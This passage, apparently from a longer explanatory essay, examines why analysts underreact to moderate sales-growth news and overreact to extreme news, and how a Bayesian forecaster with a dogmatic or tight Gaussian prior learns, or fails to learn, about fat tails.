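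A Bayesian who is unsure whether shocks are Gaussian would also average the two models' forecasts, weighting each by the probability she gives that model. Her weights would change as she saw more data, and one enormous shock could reduce the Gaussian model's weight to nearly zero. The fitted weight, however, is the same in every year and for every firm. The error pattern is also about as strong among experienced analysts as among new ones, though it should weaken with experience if a tight prior were gradually giving way to the evidence.

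### An experiment with a known process

In an experiment, researchers choose the process that generates the data, and participants have no annual reports to read. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues recruited 403 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked each to forecast for 40 rounds. They followed the design of Afrouzi and colleagues, in which participants first saw 40 past values. In each round, participants then forecast the next two values before seeing the first of them.

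One process was a rescaled version of the estimated process for sales growth, with its fat-tailed temporary shocks. The other was a Gaussian AR(1) in which each value keeps 0.2 of the previous one. The slopes of errors on revisions, by size of revision, were as follows:

| Revisions | Gaussian AR(1) | Fat-tailed process |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.44 | −0.41 |
| Lowest 40% | −0.42 | −0.49 |
| Middle 20% | −0.39 | +0.97 |
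| Highest 40% | −0.50 | −0.44 |

Under the fat-tailed process, people who made small revisions should have revised about twice as much as they did, while those who made larger revisions revised too much. Under the Gaussian process, people revised too much whether their revisions were small or large.

The slopes of the two middle groups differ by 1.36. Their standard errors are 0.39 and 0.41, which gives the difference a standard error of about 0.57. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The Gaussian results are also too imprecise to rule out a bend. They are compatible with a slope that differs by as much as 0.8, in either direction, between the middle and lowest groups.

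The comparison has two other weaknesses. First, the fat-tailed process has a hidden persistent component and the Gaussian AR(1) does not, so the processes differ in more than their tails. A cleaner control would keep the hidden component and make only the temporary shocks Gaussian. Second, participants may not have been randomly assigned to the Gaussian group. Each participant can make 39 revisions, since the first round has no earlier forecast to revise, so 403 participants would produce exactly the 15,717 observations for the fat-tailed process. The 6,942 Gaussian observations would then correspond to 178 other people, and the Gaussian process comes from the earlier experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues.

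Ignoring fat tails can't fully explain the results, even at face value. A forecaster who made only that mistake would have a slope of zero over all revisions, but the participants' slope was −0.41. The participants also underreacted only in the middle fifth of revisions, while analysts underreacted across the middle four fifths. Something else made the participants overreact to almost everything they saw, whichever process they faced.

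### Momentum and reversal in stock returns

If investors forecast the way the model describes, share prices should inherit their errors. Suppose that the price of a share equals the discounted value of forecast dividends, and that investors demand a constant return r. The return then differs from r only when forecasts change:

$$r_{t+1} - r = (F_{t+1} - F_t)\sum_{s=0}^{\infty} c^s g_{t+1+s}$$

where g is dividend growth and c is a discount factor slightly below one. After moderately good news, investors raise their forecasts too little, so the price goes on rising as later results surprise them. This is momentum. After extremely good news they raise their forecasts too much, and the price falls back when growth disappoints.

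In the 2022 paper, Larsen-Hallock and colleagues tested this on monthly returns up to January 2022 for stocks in major national indexes. They sorted stocks by their return over the previous year, excluding the latest month. Stocks with moderately high past returns later did better than stocks with moderately low ones, but the relationship reversed at both extremes. They found the same pattern in US and foreign stocks and among companies of every size, as long as they held the stocks for more than a month.

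They also simulated a trading strategy that bets on momentum for stocks between the 13th and 86th percentiles of past returns and on reversal for the rest. Its Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) was 0.61, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary momentum strategy. But they chose the two percentiles to maximize the Sharpe ratio over the same period, which they note gives the strategy the benefit of hindsight. An investor who had to choose the cut-offs in advance would probably have gained less.

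Returns are weaker evidence about beliefs than forecasts are, because prices also move when investors' appetite for risk changes or when a large fund has to sell. Either could cause a reversal after an extreme fall. Overreaction alone can also explain some reversals. *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (2018), by Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, finds that the stocks with the most optimistic analyst forecasts of long-term earnings growth earn lower returns than those with the most pessimistic. It attributes this to analysts' overreaction to past earnings growth. The fat-tails model also explains momentum, and it explains both momentum and reversal with a single mistake.

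### Rival explanations of the same errors

Diagnostic expectations are the best-known theory of overreaction. People who hold them exaggerate the probability of whatever recent news has made more likely. In the usual version,

$$F_t x_{t+1} = E_t x_{t+1} + \theta\,(E_t x_{t+1} - E_{t-1} x_{t+1})$$

where x is the variable being forecast, $E_t$ is the rational forecast and θ > 0 measures the exaggeration. The forecast always moves too far in the direction of the news, so this theory by itself cannot explain why individual analysts underreact to ordinary news.

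The theory also fits analysts' forecasts poorly after extreme growth. A diagnostic forecaster who understands the true process knows that extreme growth is mostly temporary, so she has little news to exaggerate. With θ = 1 and an earlier forecast of zero, she would overshoot by 0.43 after growth of 2 but by only 0.11 after growth of 10. Analysts do the reverse, overreacting to extreme news. The theory could still be right for other variables. Bordalo and colleagues drew their evidence from macroeconomic and financial forecasts, and Larsen-Hallock and colleagues doubt that macroeconomic series have fat enough tails, or enough data, to reveal an S-shape.

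A newer version of the theory, by Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025), lets people misjudge both what to expect on average and how uncertain the future is. Unlike the usual version, it might allow the reaction to vary with the kind of news. *Tail risk and expectations* (2026) also connects overreaction with uncertainty, but over the business cycle: when uncertainty rises in a downturn, forecasters see a recession as more likely and become more pessimistic. The S-shape in sales forecasts remains after adjusting for economy-wide volatility, so these swings can't be its main cause.

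Theories in which some analysts miss the news (sticky information) or observe it with error (noisy information) fail in the opposite direction, because they predict that the consensus moves too little whether the news is large or small. Assuming that analysts pay more attention to big news would reduce the predicted underreaction to extreme events, perhaps to zero, but would not produce overreaction.

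Combining the two kinds of theory does not help much unless the mixture changes with the size of the news. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) combines noisy information with a tendency to extrapolate too far. Forecasters in its model underreact to a shock at first and overshoot later. This pattern over time could hold for macroeconomic forecasts, but in sales forecasts analysts both underreact and overreact at the same horizon, depending on the size of the revision.

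Afrouzi and colleagues explain overreaction by the cost of using information. In their model, a forecaster has to estimate the long-run average of a series. The latest value is already on her mind, but consulting older values takes effort, so the latest value has too much influence on her estimate. For an AR(1) she forecasts

$$F_t x_{t+1} = (1-\rho)\,\hat\mu_t + \rho\,x_t$$

where $\hat\mu_t$ is her estimate of the average. When ρ is low, the forecast relies heavily on this estimate, and so a mistake in it matters more.

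Their baseline experiment, with 207 participants, supports this. When ρ was 0, so that past values carried no information about the next one, participants forecast as if it were 0.45. When ρ was 0.6, they forecast as if it were 0.85, and when it was 1, they were almost exactly right. Overreaction also fell when the researchers drew a red line at the true average, zero, or when they made participants click on the value from ten rounds earlier before making each forecast.

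The effort of recalling past data can therefore explain why participants in the fat-tails experiment overreacted on average under both processes. The basic model can't explain why they underreacted when their revisions were small. Afrouzi and colleagues extend the model with noisy signals, which produce underreaction, but the extension also needs a reason for the balance between underreaction and overreaction to shift with the size of the news. People may well both overweight the latest value and ignore fat tails.

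Insensitivity to signal strength is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out from the S-shape. In the model of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely, so they put too much weight on weak signals and too little on strong ones. The less precise their perception, the larger both mistakes are. Extreme years are the weak signals in sales growth, so these people produce the same S-shape as people who believe that shocks are Gaussian.

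This account fits the experiment somewhat better. In the Gaussian AR(1), the latest value explains only 4% of the variance of the next one, so it is a weak signal whatever its size. People who are insensitive to signal strength should therefore overreact throughout, as the participants did. A forecaster who merely believed that shocks were Gaussian would have been right about that process and would have made no predictable errors once she had learned its parameters.

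An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling participants how the process works. This could help people who have the wrong model, but not people who misjudge the strength of signals. Afrouzi and colleagues tried something similar with a linear process and 204 MIT students. They told half of the students that the process was an AR(1) and the other half only that it was a "stable random process", and the two groups made almost identical errors. The students apparently did not start with complicated non-linear ideas that the description could correct. But because the process was linear, the result doesn't show whether people would give up a linear rule when told that the largest shocks are temporary.

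## What a dogmatic prior rules out and where re-estimation leads

Analysts' sales forecasts look less rigid than a dogmatic prior implies. The defence from slow learning concerns the separate question of whether such a prior would be reasonable, which depends on how a forecaster who held it would respond to evidence.

A prior is dogmatic about a family when the probabilities it gives to the models inside add up to one, which leaves zero for everything outside. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of a model M after data D:

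$$P(M\mid D) = \frac{P(D\mid M)\,P(M)}{\sum_{M'} P(D\mid M')\,P(M')}$$

If P(M) is zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule is zero however well M predicted the data. This year's result is next year's prior, so the probability stays at zero forever.

The analyst in the 2022 model uses least squares rather than Bayes' rule, but this makes little difference. If a Bayesian is certain that growth follows an AR(p) with Gaussian shocks, and considers all values of the weights equally plausible before seeing the data, the mean of her posterior for the weights equals the least-squares estimates.

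### Three forecasters and one enormous shock

Suppose three forecasters watch the same endless series of shocks, whose variance they know. Each considers two models, a Gaussian and a fat-tailed Student-t with the exponent of 2.53 estimated for sales growth. A shock beyond six standard deviations, up or down, has a probability of about one in 500 million under the Gaussian and one in 460 under the Student-t. Each such shock multiplies the odds in favor of the Student-t by about 1.1 million.

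| Initial probability of fat tails | After one such shock | After two |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | Zero |
| One in a million | 52% | 99.9999% |
| One half | 99.9999% | Almost exactly 100% |

The second forecaster has a tight prior. Her odds on fat tails start at about a millionth of the third forecaster's, and that ratio stays the same whatever the data. If the shocks have fat tails, both sets of odds grow without limit, and once both are in the trillions, a factor of a million hardly changes the probabilities. The second and third forecasters therefore end up agreeing, but the first never joins them. If the shocks are Gaussian, all three end up agreeing, and the first was right from the start by luck. How long agreement takes depends on how much evidence ordinary years add.

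The dogmatic forecaster does respond to the shock if she is unsure of the variance. Suppose her first 30 shocks had an average square of 1 and the next shock is 10. Her estimate of the variance rises from 1 to 4.2, so the shock is now about five standard deviations instead of ten. She concludes that the world is noisier than she thought, because her family of models allows no other conclusion.

### Cromwell's rule

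Lindley (1980), in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, proposed banning such priors. A prior should give positive probability to every possible value of a quantity that can take only finitely many values, and to every range of possible values of a continuous quantity. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The rule doesn't apply to logic, so someone who has calculated the millionth digit of π may give the other nine digits probability zero.

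Lindley's example is a long sequence of zeros and ones. A forecaster who is certain that it comes from a fair coin will still put the probability of a one at ½ after a hundred zeros. If she instead lets the coin have any bias, she learns from the hundred zeros, but not from a sequence that strictly alternates, because she still predicts ½ at every step. A model in which each digit depends on the one before handles alternation but fails on 011 repeated endlessly. At each stage, the forecaster has given zero probability to the next, larger family of models.

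An analyst with an AR(2) is in the same position, because her forecasting rule stays linear however many lags she adds.

Her own beliefs also give her no reason to search for a better family. Lindley reports a theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid that a coherent forecaster is always certain of being well calibrated. She is sure that, in the long run, events to which she gives a 70% probability will happen 70% of the time. Even the forecaster who keeps predicting ½ through a run of zeros is sure that her forecasts are well calibrated.

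### The closest wrong model

If the truth lies outside the family, where does endless re-estimation lead? The answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model p is from the true distribution q:

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = E_q\!\left[\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

This is the average evidence per observation for q against p, measured in log odds. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

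Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but a forecaster is certain that the chance of heads is either 50% or 80%. The divergence from the true distribution is 0.020 for the 50% model and 0.105 for the 80% model, so each toss adds 0.085 on average to the log odds in favour of 50%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the evidence favours the fair coin by about 4,700 to 1. She is now nearly certain that the coin is fair, although it isn't, and further tosses will make her more certain.

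Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian's beliefs end up confined to the members of the family with the smallest divergence from the truth. Which members these are depends on which ones the prior includes, not on how much probability it gives each.

There may be more than one such member, and then beliefs need not settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the forecaster allows only 40% and 60% as the probability of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about a hundred, so she will be almost certain of one value, but she will switch between the two again and again as the tosses continue.

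Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that beliefs concentrate near the closest available models even when the prior covers an infinite-dimensional family, so a richer family doesn't remove the problem. Berk's theorem assumes independent observations, which yearly growth rates are not, but statisticians have since extended it to dependent data.

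### Fitting a line to fat-tailed growth

For a Gaussian AR(1) with weight b and shock variance s², the average divergence from the true process is

$$\text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln s^2 + \frac{E\big[(g_{t+1}-b\,g_t)^2\big]}{2s^2}$$

The weight appears only in the mean squared error, so the closest model is the one that least squares finds. Write m(g) for the true average of next year's growth after growth of g this year. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

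$$E\big[(g_{t+1}-b\,g_t)^2\big] = E\big[(g_{t+1}-m(g_t))^2\big] + E\big[(m(g_t)-b\,g_t)^2\big]$$

The forecaster can't affect the first part. She chooses b to minimize the second, which gives her the straight line nearest to the true curve. In the estimated model of sales growth, that line has a slope of about 0.13. More data make her estimate of the slope more precise but don't bring the line any closer to the curve. Her errors average out overall, but after growth of 10 her forecast is 1.16 too high on average, no matter how long she keeps refitting.

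She also learns the right variance but still underestimates the risk of large errors. Her estimate of s converges to about 1.5, so she expects to miss by more than nine about once in 500 million years. In the estimated model, errors that large occur about once in 600 years, or 16 times a year among 10,000 firms.

The split of the mean squared error also shows that her forecasts are worse because she insists on a linear rule. If she allowed the rule to be any curve but still insisted on Gaussian errors, the closest model would be m itself, and her forecasts would be as good as anyone's, though she would still underestimate the chance of a large miss. A belief in Gaussian shocks harms the forecast only when it forces the rule to be linear, as it does for someone who thinks growth is the sum of a lasting and a temporary component.

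Berk's theorem does not determine where re-estimation leads in some of the 2022 paper's simulations. With a tail exponent of 1.6, the variance of growth is infinite, so every Gaussian model is infinitely far from the truth and none is closest. The least-squares estimate of the weight still drifts to zero. It is the sum of products of growth rates in neighbouring years divided by the sum of squared growth rates, and the first sum rises only in proportion to the number of years, while the second rises faster. The estimate falls by very roughly half each time the data grow sixteenfold, so a forecaster who refitted forever would slowly stop responding to news.

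Non-Gaussian shocks don't always spoil a linear forecast. Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, considers an AR(1) process whose shock distribution has two peaks, one on each side of zero. It resembles the earlier coin-toss process with some noise around each outcome. The learner allows only AR(1) models with Gaussian shocks, but she still converges to the true persistence because least squares requires only that the shocks average zero.

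Her forecasts are then the true conditional averages, and the regression of errors on revisions would show no problem. But suppose the humps lie at 3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 1, which is also the standard deviation she assumes for the shock. She expects growth to fall within one point of her forecast 68% of the time, but it does so about 2% of the time. The symmetry of the humps also matters, because Ghosh's learner has no constant in her model. If the true persistence were 0.5 and the humps lay at 4 and −2, least squares would estimate it at about 0.62, because the weight would pick up part of the missing constant's effect.

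### Restrictions that resemble dogmatism

Larsen-Hallock and colleagues group their linear forecasters with several other kinds of people who use overly simple models. These people can make the same forecasts for years, but they stick to simple models for different reasons, and the reason determines what would make them stop.

Someone with a tight prior considers the better model improbable but possible, so enough data will change her mind.

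In the theory of natural expectations, proposed by Fuster, Laibson and Mendel (2010) and developed further by Fuster, Hébert and Laibson (2012), people average the rational forecast with an intuitive one that comes from a simple regression with few lags. Suppose good news raises a firm's profits for a year or two before they slowly fall back. A regression with few lags picks up the rise but misses the fall, so people become too optimistic about the long run. The weighted average fitted to sales analysts' forecasts in 2025 has the same form.

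In the sparse models of the economist Xavier Gabaix, the restriction comes from the effort that attention takes. The forecaster leaves out whatever matters too little to be worth thinking about. She might ignore fat tails because accounting for them would improve her average accuracy only slightly, even if she doesn't believe shocks are Gaussian. She would start to account for them if extreme years became expensive for her, or if software made the better rule effortless to use. Neither change would affect a forecaster whose prior gives fat tails zero probability.

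In what macroeconomists who study adaptive learning call a restricted-perceptions equilibrium, everyone uses the best forecasting rule from a family that is too narrow. The rule is best for the data the economy produces when everyone forecasts this way. Hajdini (2020), in *Misspecified Forecasts and Myopia in an Estimated New Keynesian Model*, uses a close relative of this idea. Firms forecast inflation with an AR(1) whose mean and autocorrelation match those of actual inflation in equilibrium. They use this narrow family because they don't know that all firms are alike, so they can't work out how the economy behaves and instead extrapolate from past inflation. Hajdini finds that US data from 1966 to 2018 favour such rules, combined with short horizons, over rational expectations.

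In the equilibrium, forecasts affect the outcome. Firms that expect inflation raise their prices, so the true process changes with their beliefs, and the closest model changes as they approach it. In one of Ghosh's examples, a saver overlooks a correlation between her wish to spend and the return on her wealth. She underestimates the return and saves too little, yet her estimate best fits the data that her saving generates. The sales analyst's expectations don't affect sales in any comparable way, so feedback can't explain her mistake.

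Finally, a person may have a good model but misinterpret the news. In *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, Bohren and Hauser (2024) show that many rules for misreading evidence produce the same beliefs as Bayes' rule applied to some wrong model. Often several wrong models would produce the same beliefs, so those beliefs alone can't identify the model. Bohren and Hauser prove that the model can be identified if we also know what the person expected her later beliefs to be. An experimenter could therefore ask participants, before they see a value, how far they think it will move their forecasts. None of the evidence on sales forecasts includes such a question.

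### Slow learning and a prior of zero

A prior that gives fat tails zero probability never changes, so it can't be defended on the grounds that learning is slow and the prior takes many periods to change. If one year's data favoured fat tails by a factor of a trillion, a forecaster who had given them a one-in-a-million chance would switch within the year, while a dogmatic one would carry on as before. Slow learning can explain why a tight prior lasts. Larsen-Hallock and colleagues now make a claim closer to this, saying only that forecasters' wrong model of the tails "could come from learning".

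A defender might answer that zero is a modeller's shorthand for a negligible probability. Lindley gives this reply a precise form. If a model M has a probability of 1 − ε, then treating it as certain changes the probability of any event X by less than 2ε:

$$|P(X) - P(X\mid M)| < 2\varepsilon$$

With ε at one in a million, nobody would notice the difference in ordinary forecasts, but it can be large in relative terms for rare events. The forecaster who gives fat tails one chance in a million thinks a shock beyond six standard deviations is about twice as likely as the dogmatic forecaster does, and if one occurs, she considers fat tails slightly more likely than not. The bound also holds only while ε stays small. Lindley recommends a simple model until the data suggest that it might be false, so the shorthand works only for a limited time. It may be safe in a model of analysts over twenty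 years. But it does not describe someone who would never look outside the family, so a defender who relies on it is defending a tight prior rather than a dogmatic one.

Another reply is that nobody can list every alternative. Lindley agrees that a scientist who had assigned a probability to everything would only have to calculate and never rethink, and that such scientists hardly exist. People consider new possibilities when the need arises. Setting aside 5% for "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because "something else" makes no predictions, and without predictions we can't use Bayes' rule to tell whether the data favour it.

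This is a good excuse for leaving out a model that no one has thought of, but economists had documented fat tails in company growth by 2006. An analyst who has heard of them can't use this excuse for giving them zero prior probability.

The most technical reply is that a prior over all models can also fail. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain that a Bayesian who doesn't exclude the truth will find it when an observation can take only finitely many values, as with a die, but may not when it can take infinitely many. In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior that obeys Cromwell's rule, giving positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true distribution, a geometric distribution with parameter ¼. As the data accumulate, the forecaster nevertheless becomes certain that the parameter is ¾.

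Bayesians could dismiss that prior as one that nobody would use, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at priors that practising statisticians had recommended. One was for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape, with the prior on the shape built around a fat-tailed Cauchy or Student-t distribution. If the true distribution is a certain one with three humps, the estimate ends up near a wrong value on one side of the centre about half the time and near its mirror image otherwise. The ordinary mean and median both end up near the centre.

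An analyst who puts 90% on her favourite model and spreads the other 10% over everything else may still not converge on the truth. Freedman and Diaconis (1983) show in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* that a prior that always leads to the truth may stop doing so when it is mixed with a lump of probability on a single distribution. Diaconis and Freedman (1998) find in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* that, in regressions with ever more explanatory variables, bell-shaped priors on the coefficients lead to the truth and flat ones generally do not.

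These results show that giving everything some probability isn't always safe, but they are weaker support for giving fat tails zero probability. The three-humped example doesn't resemble sales growth, and Diaconis and Freedman argue that the same estimate succeeds when the true distribution has one peak and falls away on both sides. More importantly, the analyst doesn't have to choose between autoregressions and all conceivable models. Diaconis and Freedman report that for smooth families with a finite number of parameters, a Bayesian who observes independent draws finds the truth if and only if her prior doesn't exclude it or its neighbourhood.

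For such cases, Lindley advises adding a parameter α that recovers the old model when α is zero, and starting with beliefs concentrated near zero. For fat tails, α could be 1/ν, where ν is the tail exponent of the temporary shock, so that α is zero for a Gaussian. The analyst could begin almost certain that α is tiny, forecast for years much as she does now, and still learn that it is 0.4.

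## How quickly data reveal fat tails and non-linearity

An analyst with a tight prior on Gaussian shocks will abandon it only as fast as the data reveal fat tails, and Larsen-Hallock and colleagues suggest that this happens very slowly. But the number of observations needed ranges from a handful to thousands, depending on whether the analyst is learning that the tails are fat, how fat they are, how likely the next record is, or what to expect after an extreme year.

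### Detecting fat tails

Suppose that independent shocks have a known variance of 1 and come from either a Gaussian or a Student-t distribution. If they come from the Student-t, each shock raises the log odds in its favour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence on average. When the two distributions have the same variance, the divergence is the difference between their entropies:

$$D_\nu = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2\pi e) - H_\nu$$

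where $H_\nu = -E[\ln t_\nu(x)]$ is the entropy of a Student-t with ν degrees of freedom, scaled to a variance of 1. (Its tail exponent is also ν.) Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 requires log odds of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes 3.0/D draws on average. A forecaster who starts by giving fat tails one chance in a million has another 13.8 units to make up. The figures below are this text's own calculation.

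| Degrees of freedom | Log odds per draw | Draws from even odds to 20 to 1 | Extra draws if she starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.009 | 324 | 1,494 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 64 | 295 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 15 | 71 |
| 2.53 | 0.358 | 8 | 39 |

Fatter tails take fewer draws to detect, which is the opposite of what one would expect if fat tails by themselves made learning slow. A Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom is hard to detect because it is nearly Gaussian. With the 2.53 degrees of freedom estimated for the temporary shocks to sales growth, even the forecaster who starts by giving fat tails a one-in-a-million chance reaches odds of 20 to 1 in their favor after about 47 draws.

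### Where the evidence comes from

These averages conceal how unevenly the evidence arrives. For 2.53 degrees of freedom, a shock of size x changes the log odds by

$$\ell(x) = 0.68 - 1.765\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{x^2}{0.53}\right) + \frac{x^2}{2}$$

| Size of shock, in standard deviations | Change in log odds on fat tails |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.7 |
| 1 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −1.1 |
| 3 | +0.1 |
| 4 | +2.6 |
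| 5 | +6.3 |
| 10 | +41 |

About 69% of shocks are smaller than 0.57. These slightly favour the Student-t, because a fat-tailed distribution produces more tiny shocks, as well as more huge ones, than a Gaussian with the same variance. Another 30% lie between 0.57 and 2.95 and favour the Gaussian. The 1.2% above 2.95 supply more than half of the evidence. Until a forecaster sees one of them, her evidence grows by only 0.16 per draw, so she typically needs about 18 draws rather than 8.

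In practice she doesn't know the variance either, so a run of small shocks may just mean that the variance is small. About half of samples of 58 shocks contain none beyond three standard deviations. In those samples the variance averages 0.47 instead of 1, and a Gaussian with that lower variance fits so well that the evidence against it builds at only about 0.05 per shock. At that rate, reaching 20 to 1 takes nearly 60 shocks.

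A large enough shock is still decisive evidence of fat tails. In the earlier case, 30 shocks with an average square of 1 are followed by one of 10. If she is sure that the variance is 1, the odds of fat tails rise by a factor of about $10^{18}$. If her Gaussian model leaves the variance open, they rise by a factor of about 1.4 million, which makes fat tails more likely than not even if she initially gave them a probability of one in a million.

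The Gaussian part of growth also makes the fat tails harder to detect. In the estimates by Larsen-Hallock and colleagues, the persistent component accounts for about 24% of the variance of growth. Comparing growth itself, rather than the temporary shock, with a Gaussian of the same variance roughly halves the evidence, from 0.36 to 0.19 per year. The average wait for 20 to 1 then doubles to about 16 years if the variance is known. If it is unknown, an analyst with 30 years of data on one firm could easily still be undecided.

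Detection is much slower if the tails become fat only far from the centre. *Heavy-Tailed Density Estimation* (2022) notes that two distributions can be almost identical overall and still have tails that thin out at entirely different rates. If shocks are Gaussian 999 times out of 1,000 and catastrophic otherwise, nobody can learn this from the first few hundred ordinary draws. The slow-learning defence is sound for such a process until the first catastrophe. But a Student-t fits the whole distribution of sales growth well, so ordinary years also provide some evidence of fat tails.

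### Learning how fat the tails are

In *Particle Learning for Fat-Tailed Distributions*, Lopes and Polson (2016) follow a forecaster who updates her beliefs about the tails after every observation. She compares two models with a sequential Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to all the data so far. Under general conditions, this ratio identifies the true model.

By their reckoning, about 20 draws from a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom are enough to reject a Gaussian strongly, but rejecting that Student-t takes about 150 Gaussian draws. A single enormous shock can refute the Gaussian, whereas only a long absence of such shocks counts against fat tails. (Their Student-t has a variance of 3 and their Gaussian a variance of 1, so some of the evidence is simply that the shocks are larger. The numbers therefore aren't comparable with the table above.)

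Estimating the exponent takes longer. Lopes and Polson simulated draws from a Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom, with a uniform prior over the possible degrees of freedom. The first 150 draws were fairly uninformative, and after 200 the forecaster still gave a noticeable probability to values above 10. In a longer simulation with a different prior, her beliefs took about 500 draws to settle close to 4. Until then, the prior matters a great deal. A uniform prior puts most of its weight on nearly Gaussian distributions, and in samples of up to 100 draws it made the tails look much thinner than they were.

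In real data, fat tails can be hard to distinguish from changing volatility. Lopes and Polson studied daily S&P 500 returns from 2007 to 2010 with models in which volatility could vary over time. All three Student-t versions predicted better than the Gaussian one. But during the crisis, from July 2008 to March 2009, the evidence shifted towards thinner tails, because a burst of high volatility could explain the extreme days by itself. The evidence shifted back towards fatter tails when the crisis eased.

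These forecasters assume that the whole distribution is a Student-t, so they can use every observation to estimate the exponent. Statisticians who don't want to assume this usually keep only the largest observations. The standard error of the exponent is then roughly the exponent divided by the square root of the number they keep. To reduce that error to 10% of the exponent, they need about 100 extreme observations. If they count the top 5% as extreme, they need 2,000 observations in all, which a researcher with a large database has but an analyst who studies one firm doesn't.

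### Shocks larger than any so far

*Evaluating probabilities without model risk* (2025) explains that, for independent draws from any continuous distribution, the chance that the next draw exceeds the largest of the previous n is 1/(n + 1) on average. If annual growth rates are such draws, then after 30 years of data the chance that next year's growth sets a new record is 1 in 31 on average. A forecaster can calculate this without knowing anything about the tails.

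The true probability that the next shock exceeds the largest of her 30 varies widely around this average. It lies between about 1 in 585 and 1 in 11 in 90% of samples. She may see a larger shock soon if the largest so far was modest, or wait centuries if it was a freak. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can estimate this probability to within a small percentage error for every possible distribution. To do better, the forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

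She also needs the exponent to know how large a record-breaking shock will be. Suppose the largest shock so far is three standard deviations. A larger one averages 3.3 standard deviations under a Gaussian and about 5 under a Student-t with 2.53 degrees of freedom.

Prior beliefs have a lasting influence on estimates for events this rare. According to *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024), this happens when an event's probability is around 1/n or less, where n is the sample size. In one of the paper's examples, the prior average is one in 1,000 and the sample size is 100. The estimate falls to about one in 11,000 if the event never occurs in the sample, but rises to about one in 109 if it occurs once. Two analysts whose records differ by a single year could disagree by a factor of about 100.

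Comparing the probabilities of two rare events is no easier. An analyst might want to know, for example, whether a collapse in sales is more likely than an equally large boom. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2016), in *Bayesian Posteriors For Arbitrarily Rare Events*, show that a Bayesian needs enough data for the rarer kinds of event to have had a fair chance of happening several times. Even that much data may not be enough without some restriction on her prior.

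### Averages, variances and better estimators

Fat tails also make ordinary statistics less reliable, and here the details of the exponent matter. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures how quickly averaging removes noise. Let M(n) be the expected absolute deviation of a sum of n draws from its mean. He defines κ by

$$\frac{M(n)}{M(1)} = n^{1/(2-\kappa)}$$

For a Gaussian, κ is 0 and the error of the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If κ were 1, the error of the sum would grow in proportion to $n$, so averaging would not reduce the error at all.

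Taleb concludes that matching the reliability of 30 Gaussian draws takes 120 draws from a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, and 543 from a one-sided Pareto distribution with the same tail exponent. Both numbers rest on an approximation and are too high. His exact formula for this Student-t gives $M(n)/M(1) \approx \sqrt{\pi n/2} - 1/3$. Setting $M(n)/n$ equal to the Gaussian value of $M(1)/\sqrt{30}$ gives n ≈ 44. The Pareto needs at most 114 draws. With an exponent of 3, then, fat tails make the average somewhat harder to learn but don't change how fast the error shrinks as draws accumulate.

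His warning applies with full force to exponents below 2, and these come up as soon as the forecaster estimates a variance. Squaring a variable halves its tail exponent, a rule that *Asymptotic Properties of the Partition Function and Applications in Tail Index Inference* (2013) states for any power. Shocks with an exponent of 2.53 have squares with an exponent of 1.265. The generalised central limit theorem, which *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Conditionally Heteroscedastic Models* (2012) sets out, then says that the sum of n squares misses its expected value by an amount proportional to $n^{1/1.265}$. Dividing by n gives the error of the sample variance:

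$$n^{1/1.265 - 1} \approx n^{-0.21}$$

To halve this error, the forecaster needs about 27 times as much data ($2^{1/0.21}$), compared with four times as much for Gaussian shocks. This also matters for a least-squares forecaster, because her estimated weight depends on the sum of squared growth.

Work on robust estimation shows that some of the difficulty comes from using simple averages. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) limits the influence of extreme observations when estimating a mean. In experiments on simple mixtures of Gaussians, with samples of 100 to 2,000, this narrowed confidence intervals by more than 25%.

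Another method, the median of means, divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. With 25 observations in five blocks, a shock of 50 raises the overall average by 2 points and the average of its own block by 10. The median barely moves, because one strange block cannot outvote the other four. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove that with probability 1 − δ its error is at most

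$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

as long as the variance σ² is finite. The best general guarantee for the ordinary average is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n\delta}$. When δ is one in 1,000, the median of means has a guaranteed error less than half as large. When δ is one in 100, its guarantee is slightly worse. It also needs 56 blocks of at least two observations for the one-in-1,000 guarantee, so an analyst with 30 years of data can't use it.

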